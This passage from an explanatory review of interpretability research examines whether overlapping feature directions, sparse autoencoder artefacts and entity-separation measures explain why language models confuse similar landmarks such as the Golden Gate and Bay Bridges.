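| San Francisco | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Opening year | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The CI is 0.23, the value for San Francisco. For a question with only two directions, the CI is half the size of their cosine similarity.

The formula ignores the sign of an overlap, although the toy networks removed negative interference much more easily than positive. It also covers only the directions a researcher includes. The table omits the Bay Bridge, for example, because the question does not mention it. If its direction had cosines of 0.6 with the Golden Gate Bridge, 0.5 with San Francisco and 0.1 with "opening year", adding it would raise the CI to 0.30. Lu and colleagues' definition allows features that are merely relevant to a question, but in their experiments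 they estimated directions only from the concepts that a question combines.

They used the model's residual-stream activations on prompts that contain only one of the concepts. They did not try to identify individual features, on the grounds that sparse autoencoders would add further assumptions.

### Subtracting what prompts have in common

An activation reflects the format of the prompt and the type of task as well as the concept of interest, and prompts of the same type share this background. Suppose two activations share a background vector of length 3, and each also contains its own vector of length 1, with all three vectors at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of the activations is 0.9, although the vectors specific to each do not overlap.

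Lu and colleagues therefore sort activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles. They found the clusters by eye for their main language model and with an automatic method for the others.

On two-hop questions, which require a model to combine two facts, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.210 with centring and +0.178 without it. The researchers attribute the reversal to Simpson's paradox. Typical angles and error rates varied between pairs of clusters, which hid the trend within individual pairs, where more interference went with more errors.

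For landmarks, the choice of cluster would change what the angle means. The two bridges in the earlier example shared three features of equal strength (bridge, San Francisco and the 1930s) and each had one of its own, so their cosine was 0.75. If the cluster contains bridges from all over the world, subtracting its average removes roughly the bridge feature, and the cosine falls to about 0.67. If it contains many bridges built in San Francisco in the 1930s, subtracting its average removes all three shared features, and the cosine falls to about zero.

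### Small transformers and simple commands

The most controlled experiment used SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions. They trained each one on 100,000 examples covering between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, then tested it on commands left out of training. They computed the direction for "jump" by averaging the activations at that word across all the training commands that contained it.

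To measure how well interference predicted failures, they ranked the test commands from highest to lowest CI. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the failures come first and about the failure rate if the order is random. A 12-dimensional model trained on 4% of the commands failed on 30% of the test commands, and its ranking scored 0.46. The rankings beat chance, though sometimes only slightly, in all 11 models with enough failures and successes for a reliable comparison.

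Because SCAN's training data is fully known, the researchers could check some rival explanations. The trend generally held among commands of the same length. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than either the concepts' frequency or how often they occurred together.

They also trained models on identical data from different random starts and kept the 75 that still made enough errors. If the data alone determined which commands were hard, another model's ranking should predict a model's errors as well as its own ranking does. On average, a model's own ranking beat about 41 of the other 74, compared with 37 expected by chance. This difference was statistically significant but small, so most of what the angles predicted may have come from the shared data.

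The trend was weaker for the shortest commands, which combined only two concepts. Lu and colleagues found that many of the failures on these commands were what they call operator confusion, such as answering "jump twice" with three jumps. Of their results, this is the closest to giving one bridge the other's year, because the model acts as if it had received a neighbouring concept. The score does not capture this error well, probably because "thrice" is not in the command and the formula therefore leaves it out.

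### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question might ask for the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues split each question into its parts, here "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell", and kept only the questions where the model answered both parts correctly. They then used the angle between the activations at the last token of each part to predict whether the model would answer the full question correctly, without running it.

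| Model | Failure rate | Score of the CI ranking | Correlation between CI and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

The rankings beat chance in all three models. For Llama, the researchers also sorted the questions into bins by interference and compared the bins' accuracies. Across bins, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855 (an appendix gives its magnitude as 0.885), which suggests a far closer relationship than the −0.210 for single questions.

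Both numbers can be right, because averaging within a bin removes most of the variation between individual answers. If accuracy rises evenly across ten bins of equal size, from 10% in the bin with the most interference to 35% in the bin with the least, the correlation between the bins is perfect, but the correlation for single answers is only about −0.19. The binned figure shows that the trend is regular, but the single-question figure is a better guide to how well interference predicts the result on a particular question. By that measure, interference accounts for about 4% of the variation in Llama's answers.

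In OLMo and Qwen, the tenth of questions with the most interference were slightly easier than the trend predicted. Lu and colleagues suggest that the closest concepts may sometimes help each other, as related words did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. If so, a very small angle between two landmarks would not necessarily cause the most errors.

The interference score predicted accuracy less reliably across question types. More interference correlated with lower accuracy in Llama (−0.61), but the correlations for OLMo (−0.36) and Qwen (−0.25) were not statistically significant.

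### Facts in ten other languages

In the multilingual experiment, the two things to combine were a fact and a language. To predict whether a model could complete "The capital of Spain is" in Spanish, Lu and colleagues compared the model's activation for the English sentence with a set of directions that describe Spanish text in general. They ranked the facts separately within each language so that differences in difficulty between languages did not affect the result.

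In Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking beat chance in all ten languages. The gain was largest in Dutch, with a score of 0.419 against a failure rate of 0.219, and smallest in Korean, with 0.769 against 0.710. In Llama-2-7B, the ranking also scored above the failure rate in all ten, although the small gain in Japanese could be due to chance.

Qwen2.5-14B was an exception in Chinese, where its ranking scored 0.226 against a failure rate of 0.237, slightly worse than a random order. Its ranking worked in the other nine languages. Qwen's training text includes a great deal of Chinese, so Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-centred fact with the language.

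If the explanation is correct, the angle between two concepts matters only when a model combines them. A model trained on many mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge's opening year might retrieve it as a single association. The angle between the bridge and the idea of an opening year would then be a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly.

### From combining concepts to confusing landmarks

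Lu and colleagues did not change any angles, so the training text could have produced both the small angles and the errors. They ruled out simple counts of frequency and co-occurrence as the explanation in SCAN, but had no such counts for the language models. OLMo's training text is public and would allow the same check. Text that seldom distinguishes between the two bridges, for example, might cause both their similar representations and the wrong year. Testing whether the angle itself contributes to errors would require changing it and seeing whether the error rate changes too.

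Using whole activations creates a different uncertainty. When a model is about to complete "author of *1984*", its last activation probably already contains information about George Orwell, and so does the activation for his birth year. The angle between the two could be small because they share this information, even if the directions of separate features don't overlap, as in the earlier example of the two bridges.

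Going from results about combining concepts to claims about confusing them is the largest inference. The wrong answers to two-hop questions could be of any kind. Both concepts in the score also belong in the question, whereas the 1936 error involves one that the question leaves out. A direct test would measure the angle between the model's representations of each pair of landmarks and check whether the model swaps facts most often between the closest pairs, using only facts that it can recall separately. The results for combined concepts make a link between angle and swapped facts more plausible, but the angle could predict failed combinations without predicting swaps.

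### Steering with unrelated features

A different kind of experiment also provides causal evidence that overlap affects a model's output. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of features that overlap even though their meanings seem unrelated, then strengthened one and watched for signs of the other. They used two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, with sparse autoencoders that divide each layer's activations into 32,768 features.

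The selection had three steps:

- A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and an embedding model measured how similar the descriptions were. The researchers grouped features with similar meanings into clusters.
- They chose target features at random, 480 in GPT-2 and 180 in Pythia.
- For each target, they picked features from other clusters whose directions had different amounts of overlap with it, in bands from 0–0.1 up to 0.4–1.

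They then pushed the model's activations along each chosen feature and measured how far the predicted next words moved toward words that normally activate the target. More overlap produced a larger shift, even after they controlled for similarity of meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia.

Some effect of this kind follows from the geometry, because pushing an activation by 10 along a direction that has a cosine of 0.4 with the target direction also moves it by 4 along the target direction. The experiment also shows that the later layers do not filter all of this out. However, Gong and colleagues tuned the strength of each push, up to 20 in either direction, to be effective while keeping the output coherent. Ordinary text may never activate the features that strongly.

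In a milder test, the researchers changed only the prompt, adding a snippet of text that activates the overlapping feature before the input. The predictions again moved toward the target, and more so with greater overlap, but the overall shift was smaller. This test is closer to a case where a passage about one landmark affects the answer about another.

They also pushed along gradient directions, calculated from the words that activate a feature most. This had about ten times the effect of pushing along the features themselves, but the effect hardly depended on the overlap. Gradients from the target's own words worked less well than those from the supposedly interfering features. If overlap with the target caused the effect, gradients from the target's own words should have worked best, so these larger effects are weaker evidence about overlap.

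### Do the same overlaps occur in other models?

Gong and colleagues then tested whether overlaps found in both small models also affect larger ones. They added words that activate the overlapping features to the prompts of three larger models and counted how often a word of the target type entered the 30 most likely next words. The table compares words from features with high overlap with random words.

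| Model | Target: locations | Target: numbers | Target: science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% vs 18.2% | 31.9% vs 30.6% | 20.1% vs 17.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.7% vs 10.7% | 29.9% vs 27.2% | 20.4% vs 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.2% vs 24.5% | 8.9% vs 7.1% | 48.2% vs 42.2% |

Eight of the nine differences were statistically significant, but none exceeded six percentage points, and several other types of target showed no clear transfer. For numbers, words from low-overlap features did slightly better than those from high-overlap features in two of the three models. The words sometimes failed even in the small models that supplied them. In Pythia, high-overlap words for science succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for random words. These results make it hard to attribute all of the larger models' gains to overlaps they share with the small ones.

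Gong and colleagues pushed two of the larger models along gradients, tuned the strength of the push, and report a success rate above 95% for locations, names and emotions. A weakness of this method, as described earlier, is that its effect in the small models did not follow the overlap.

Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition is not random. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, by contrast, calls interference weights "essentially noise", though it concerns connections between features and not the features' own directions. Incidental overlap should differ between models trained separately, but Gong and colleagues found 459,229 pairs of features that overlapped in both small models despite descriptions with little in common. The count alone does not show that such pairs are more common than chance would produce, because a single dictionary of 32,768 features contains more than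 500 million pairs.

Some of the seemingly unrelated pairs may be related. When two language models looked for less obvious connections, at least one found a plausible link in 27.7% of cases. In a stricter test with 3,800 pairs, GPT-5-mini chose between a high-overlap pair and a pair with equally similar descriptions but much lower overlap. It judged the high-overlap pair more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. One pair connects Beethoven with expressions of frustration or suffering. Both annotating models rejected the link, but the researchers note that texts about Beethoven often discuss his deafness. Structural overlap could explain why the same pairs recur.

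This study would have excluded the two San Francisco bridges, because features for the two would probably fall into the same cluster. The experiment also measured drift toward words associated with the target rather than testing factual recall. It shows that pushing on one feature can affect the output of another, but not whether a normally active Golden Gate feature would have a large enough effect to change a year in the model's answer.

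### How often features are active together

A steering experiment forces an overlap to have an effect, even if the two features would seldom meet in ordinary text. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle alone is a poor measure of interference for this reason. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

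Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. For example, with made-up numbers:

| Pair of features | ρ | π | M | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge and Bay Bridge | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.00024 |
| Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco | 0.2 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.0016 |

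The two bridge features overlap three times as much as the bridge and city features do, but the bridge and city features have almost seven times the effective interference because they are active together 20 times as often. If two features are never active together, their effective interference is zero, whatever the angle between them.

Costa and Tolooshams call interference constructive when its value is positive, meaning the two contributions reinforce each other, and destructive when its value is negative, meaning they partly cancel. These terms do not mean that the interference improves or worsens the result.

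They tested the idea on sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time. In the most constrained design, the encoder, which detects the features, had to use the same directions as the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. During training, the squared effective interference fell from its peak even though the total squared overlap between directions rose, so someone who looked only at the angles would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

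Their explanation is that training pushes directions apart only when the features are active together. For two active features in this design, one small training step of size η changes their cosine similarity from ρ to approximately

ρ − 2ηρ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²

where d is a feature's direction and z is its strength. If ρ is 0.3, both strengths are 1 and η is 0.01, the cosine falls to about 0.292. Inputs that activate only one of the two exert no such direct pressure, so a pair that rarely meets can keep its overlap.

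When an autoencoder's encoder and decoder can use different directions, even features that often occur together can stay close together, because the encoder can cancel the overlap. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If the encoder measures the first feature along (1, −0.75), the result is 1 when that feature is active and 0 when the other one is. When Costa and Tolooshams trained autoencoders of this kind, features that were often strongly active together tended to overlap positively in the decoder, while the encoder's cross-talk between them stayed near zero.

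This weakens the inference from a small angle to a likely error. Gong and colleagues chose pairs by the angle between their decoder directions, so they may have selected many whose overlap has little effect in ordinary use. The problem affects the compositional score of Lu and colleagues less, since both concepts have a role in every question they scored, but the score ignores how strongly each concept is active. It also assumes that a small angle makes two concepts hard to read separately, which may not be true if the model's later layers read them along well-chosen directions. Costa and Tolooshams studied the encoders of autoencoders, so it is only an inference that the layers of a language model do the same. They also caution that effective interference by itself is not evidence of how a model behaves.

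Their measure alone would not identify a confusion between landmarks either. If a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge falsely activated a feature for the Bay Bridge, the measure would count the two features as active together, just as it would for a sentence comparing the bridges. Telling these cases apart requires features that each clearly stand for a particular landmark and texts known to be about only one of those landmarks.

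## What sparse autoencoders show about landmark features

The best-known feature that appears to represent a single landmark is one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their paper, shows what the feature responds to and how it can change the model's output, but does not test whether the model confuses the bridge with other landmarks.

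### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE takes an activation x and calculates a strength for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions in proportion to those strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads entry i, dᵢ is the direction the decoder adds for it, and aᵢ and b are biases. The result x̂ approximates x. Researchers call the entries latents or features, although a latent is only an estimate of a feature the model uses.

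Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second term penalizes the total strength of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.

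A sparse autoencoder's training loss has one term for reconstruction error and one for sparsity. Neither term measures whether a latent matches a feature of the model. Researchers hope that minimizing both will produce such matches, but they have to check this separately.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The unexplained variation could contain information the model uses to tell landmarks apart.

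### What the two landmark features respond to

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary, while a broader feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions comes from the smallest. The broader feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge as well as the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel. The two features belong to separate decompositions of the same activations, so they don't show how one dictionary divides landmarks between a general and a specific feature.

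To check these descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the marked words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the marked words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it clearly identifies the marked words.

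At high activations, the ratings agreed closely with the descriptions. Essentially all of the Golden Gate feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers had chosen features with straightforward interpretations, so the results don't show how specific a typical feature is.

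They offer several explanations for the weak activations. The strength might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant, or the feature might respond weakly to anything related to the bridge. The SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong. Finally, there might be interference within the model itself. Only this explanation would support a role for superposition in confusing two bridges, but the ratings cannot distinguish it from the others.

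The ratings measure specificity, which is how often the text is about the bridge when the feature is active. Statisticians call this precision. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the text is about the bridge. Suppose the feature is active in 60 of 100 sentences about the bridge and in 20 sentences about other things. Its specificity is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its sensitivity is 60%.

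Beckmann and Queloz explain that sensitivity alone would not identify a Golden Gate Bridge feature, because a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also respond to that bridge. They count the feature as specific if only the Golden Gate Bridge produces its strongest activations, even if other landmarks activate it weakly.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. In every example they show, the Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of any feature. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence is an easy case, and the check does not measure how the feature responds to passing or indirect references.

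### The objection from weak activations

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on an online forum, objects to naming the feature after its strongest activations and compares this to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post estimates by eye from the published graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the cases in which the feature is active. Anthropic's own ratings class the text at the median activation as "irrelevant".

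This would be a problem for anyone who used a feature as an alarm. In the post's example, a system that shut down whenever a feature for code errors was active would produce many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

The main reply is that strong activations have more influence on the output. Templeton and colleagues also make this point and doubt that very weak activations mean much. They had observed that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the post adds that removing weak activations does some harm to a model's predictions, but less than removing strong ones, and suggests weighting each activation by its strength. If 90% of activations have a strength of 1 and are unrelated to the bridge, while the other 10% have a strength of 20 and refer to it, the bridge accounts for about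 69% of the total activation strength.

The reply explains what the feature mainly does better than it rules out confusion between landmarks. If a sentence about the Bay Bridge weakly activates the Golden Gate feature, that weak activation could cause the error. It might be too small to matter, or it might decide between two years whose logits are nearly equal. Ratings of how well a text matches the feature's name can't settle this, because they don't measure the activation's effect on the answer.

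The post proposes testing sensitivity by finding every occurrence of "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large collection of text and plotting how strongly the feature responds. Repeating this with "Bay Bridge" would show how well the feature separates the two.

### The feature's neighbours and its effect on the output

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features whose directions had a high cosine similarity with that of the Golden Gate feature. Close to it, they found features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were farther away, and those for tourist destinations in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. Structural overlap would produce this pattern. But the comparison uses decoder directions, and Costa and Tolooshams found that an encoder can cancel overlap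 between these.

To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects the output, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest observed activation. The model normally answered questions about its physical form by saying it didn't have one. With the feature fixed, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours. It mentioned the bridge in reply to most questions, and when asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

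The model described itself in terms that were true of the bridge but not of the model, which resembles entity confusion. The experiment shows that strengthening the feature can cause such an answer, but ordinary text may never have so strong an effect, as with the steering experiments described earlier. The researchers also did not measure what happened to facts about other bridges, which requires a different kind of editing test.

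### Which landmarks have their own feature

The dictionary can lack a feature for a landmark even when the model has a lot of information about it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To search for a feature, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

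They also examined how the results depended on a concept's frequency in the training text, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts usually had a feature, and larger dictionaries also had features for rarer ones. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

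| Total latents | Share never active in the sample | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

Suppose the training text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge once in 2 million tokens and the Bay Bridge once in 50 million. By this rule, the largest dictionary would probably have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge but not for the Bay Bridge. The model may still be able to tell them apart. Templeton and colleagues point out that several features together can identify something that has no feature of its own. In their example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to specify New York City.

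### How a dictionary can mislead

In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries had one "San Francisco" feature, which split into two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. All three dictionaries describe the same model, so whether two landmarks share a latent depends partly on dictionary size. A researcher who saw only the smallest dictionary might think the model treats places in San Francisco alike.

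Feature absorption is less obvious. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it with a simple spelling task in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent appeared to respond to words that start with S, but it didn't activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" was active instead and contained part of the "starts with S" direction, though its name didn't suggest this. When the researchers removed that part, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on whether the model gave the right first letter.

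The sparsity penalty causes this when one feature is active only if a broader one is active too. Suppose the model represents the Golden Gate Bridge as s + g, where s and g are perpendicular unit vectors, s for San Francisco landmarks and g for the bridge specifically. An SAE can reconstruct this exactly with two latents of strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. It can also use a single latent with the direction (s + g)/√2 and a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41. Training favours the second solution, so the latent for San Francisco landmarks would respond to Alcatraz and the Presidio but not to the Golden Gate Bridge.

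Absorption can also make two landmarks appear to overlap. If the Bay Bridge latent also absorbs s, its direction is (s + b)/√2. The cosine similarity between the two bridges' latents is then 0.5, even if the model's bridge-specific directions, g and b, are perpendicular. Some of the closeness between neighbouring landmark latents could therefore come from how the SAE divides up shared properties.

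Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They measured it only for first letters, so applying their findings to landmarks is an inference.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem, which a larger dictionary reduces. If a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it may mix part of one feature into the latent for the other, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

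In one example, a sparse autoencoder has a single latent to represent two perpendicular features, which could stand for San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge. The San Francisco feature is active alone in 30% of texts and together with the bridge feature in 10%, and the bridge feature is never active alone. A latent that represented only San Francisco would have an average squared error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the San Francisco feature and 0.29 with the bridge feature. A researcher would probably still label this latent "San Francisco", but steering the model with it would also push the output toward the bridge.

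If the Golden Gate Bridge and the Bay Bridge tend to appear in the same texts, and the dictionary has a latent only for the Golden Gate, that latent might include some of the Bay Bridge direction. It would then respond weakly to text about the Bay Bridge, even if the model's own features for the two bridges didn't interfere with each other. In the experiments, a strong sparsity penalty prevented this mixing when the correlation was weak. When two features tended not to appear together and only one had a latent, that latent included a negative amount of the other feature.

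The researchers looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to existing SAEs and training them further. They then measured how much further the original latents had moved along the new latents' directions than expected by chance. They found some hedging at every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more in the smaller SAEs.

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
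| What happens | Several narrow latents replace a broad one | A specific latent takes over part of a broad one, which then stays silent | A latent includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More splitting | More absorption | Less hedging |
| How it could mislead about two bridges | They share a latent in one dictionary but not in another | Their latents overlap because both contain a shared property | The latent for one responds to the other |

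No dictionary size avoids all three problems. Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, reduce absorption, but hedging is worse in the small inner dictionaries.

### Why a shared latent is not evidence of confusion

The monuments feature responds to both the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge because they share a property, and other features can distinguish them. The overlap is therefore not evidence that the model places the Eiffel Tower in San Francisco. A shared feature would indicate confusion only if the features that distinguish the landmarks were missing, too weak or unused in producing the answer.

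In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) gave Mistral-7B the names of 20,343 towns and cities in the UK, Italy and four US states. Each name came with its province, state or UK country, to help distinguish places such as Liverpool in England and Liverpool in New York State. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt and trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the averages from a middle layer. They then used Moran's I, a standard measure of spatial clustering, to look for latents with similar values in neighbouring places.

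Researchers found 67 latents with a clear geographical pattern. One had high values throughout southern Italy, although the prompts named only individual provinces. Another had high values for cities such as New York, London and Milan. A third had high values around Venice and Liverpool. The researchers considered whether this third latent represented historic ports and industrial areas, but its values were not high for Genoa and other places with a similar history.

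The latent might combine two unrelated features, or it might represent a property that the researchers did not recognise. Neither possibility implies that the model confuses Venice with Liverpool. The study recorded activations but did not ask the model about either place, so it could not show whether the model ever swaps facts about them.

There are also signs that this SAE did not separate features well. Only about 154 of its latents were ever active, and the other 99.53% were zero for every place name in the data. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so the SAE, which was meant to expand the activations, in practice compressed them. It could not have had a separate latent for each of the 20,343 places. De Sabbata and colleagues call their results preliminary and say the decomposition needs further work.

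### How reliable are SAEs in 2026?

An SAE can score well and still miss most of the features in its data, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If language models are similar, an SAE is more likely to represent a famous bridge correctly than an obscure one.

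The same researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. The scores were similar:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether descriptions predict a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept from its latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
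| Changing a chosen attribute by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions. Its directions may still be useful. Shi and colleagues note that training could still adjust other parts of the partly random versions. They also cite a test of a known circuit in a language model, in which random decoder directions did much worse than trained ones.

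Some of the tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard set, and recommends against using two of them. One of the two, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents most important for recognising one category and checks whether related categories remain recognisable, which is close to measuring whether an SAE keeps similar entities apart. But in one common setting the score fell as the SAEs trained for longer. In another it averaged only 0.094, and the scores of two SAEs would have had to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable.

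Spurious correlation removal, the other evaluation that Chanin rejects, had a similar flaw. Shi and colleagues report that it ranked an ideal dictionary, built from the true features of artificial data, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

RAVEL, another SAEBench evaluation, is the most relevant to landmarks. It tests whether editing latents can change an attribute of one entity without affecting related entities. Its score for separating attributes varied by only about 0.2% between repeated runs, and it was one of the few scores that could distinguish very similar SAEs. Chanin could not compare it with known features because it requires a real language model. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison of attribute editing, which also used RAVEL, the partly random SAEs did as well as the trained ones. A RAVEL score may therefore be repeatable without showing that the latents match the model's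 own features.

The most reliable evaluation in the audit tests how well a few latents can identify a concept across 113 datasets. Even this evaluation separated variants of the same design poorly. Shi and colleagues also report that ordinary probes trained directly on activations did better on average than probes trained on SAE latents, including when training data was scarce or some labels were wrong.

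When a researcher can name the two landmarks in advance, a probe is a better starting point than an SAE because it does not depend on whether a dictionary contains a latent for each of them. An SAE is more useful for finding a shared property or an influence that nobody thought to label.

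## Measuring whether related entities are kept apart

Researchers can test whether a model keeps the two bridges apart by measuring how well its activations separate them, or by asking it about both bridges and counting the mix-ups. These tests mostly involve observing the model without changing it, so they are fairly easy to run but provide limited evidence about causes.

### Purity and inverse purity

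In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well GPT-2, Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B separate entities. They used about 165,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities, and recorded the activation at the last token of each mention. These models process text from left to right, so the activation for a name cannot reflect the words that follow it. They therefore entered each sentence twice in a row and used the mention in the second copy.

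They averaged the activations for each entity to get its centroid, then assigned every mention to the nearest centroid. The mentions assigned to one centroid form a cluster. Two scores describe the result:

- Purity is the share of a cluster's mentions that belong to its most common entity.
- Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that fall in its own cluster.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher has ten mentions of each bridge:

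| | Nearest to the Golden Gate centroid | Nearest to the Bay Bridge centroid | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Bay Bridge | 4 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Purity | 9/13 = 0.69 | 6/7 = 0.86 | |

Four mentions of the Bay Bridge lie closer to the Golden Gate centroid than to their own, which lowers the purity of the Golden Gate cluster and the inverse purity of the Bay Bridge. Only one Golden Gate mention lies closer to the Bay Bridge centroid, so the scores also show that the model represents the Bay Bridge less distinctly.

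Sakata and colleagues combined purity (P) and inverse purity (I) into an F1 score, 2PI/(P + I), where a score of 1 means complete separation. In the example, F1 is 0.78 for the Golden Gate Bridge and 0.71 for the Bay Bridge.

### One name for two places

The researchers tested ambiguous names, such as "Georgia" (the country or the US state), separately from entities with several names, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. For each, they plotted F1 from the easiest cases to the hardest and took the area under the curve (AUC), which works roughly like an average F1.

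| Source of the vectors | AUC, ambiguous names | AUC, varied names |
|---|---|---|
| One random vector for each name | 0.375 | 0.413 |
| FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector | 0.352 | 0.611 |
| A new random vector for each mention | 0.666 | 0.003 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 0 | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 1 | 0.808 | 0.473 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 32 (the last) | 0.877 | 0.635 |

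At layer 0, the model has not yet used any context, so "Georgia" has the same vector whichever place it means. The score is therefore only 0.381, close to the score from giving each name one random vector. Most of the improvement comes in the first layer, where attention can first bring in information from other words in the sentence. By layer 8 the score is 0.87, and the two Georgias form separate groups in a plot of the activations.

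The rise from 0.38 to 0.87 is less impressive when compared with the results for random vectors. Giving every mention its own random vector scores 0.67 on ambiguous names, a result Sakata and colleagues regard as coincidence. The same method scores almost zero on varied names, so the model's score there is much more convincing. The researchers suggest that separation on varied names declines in later layers because the model is preparing to predict the next word.

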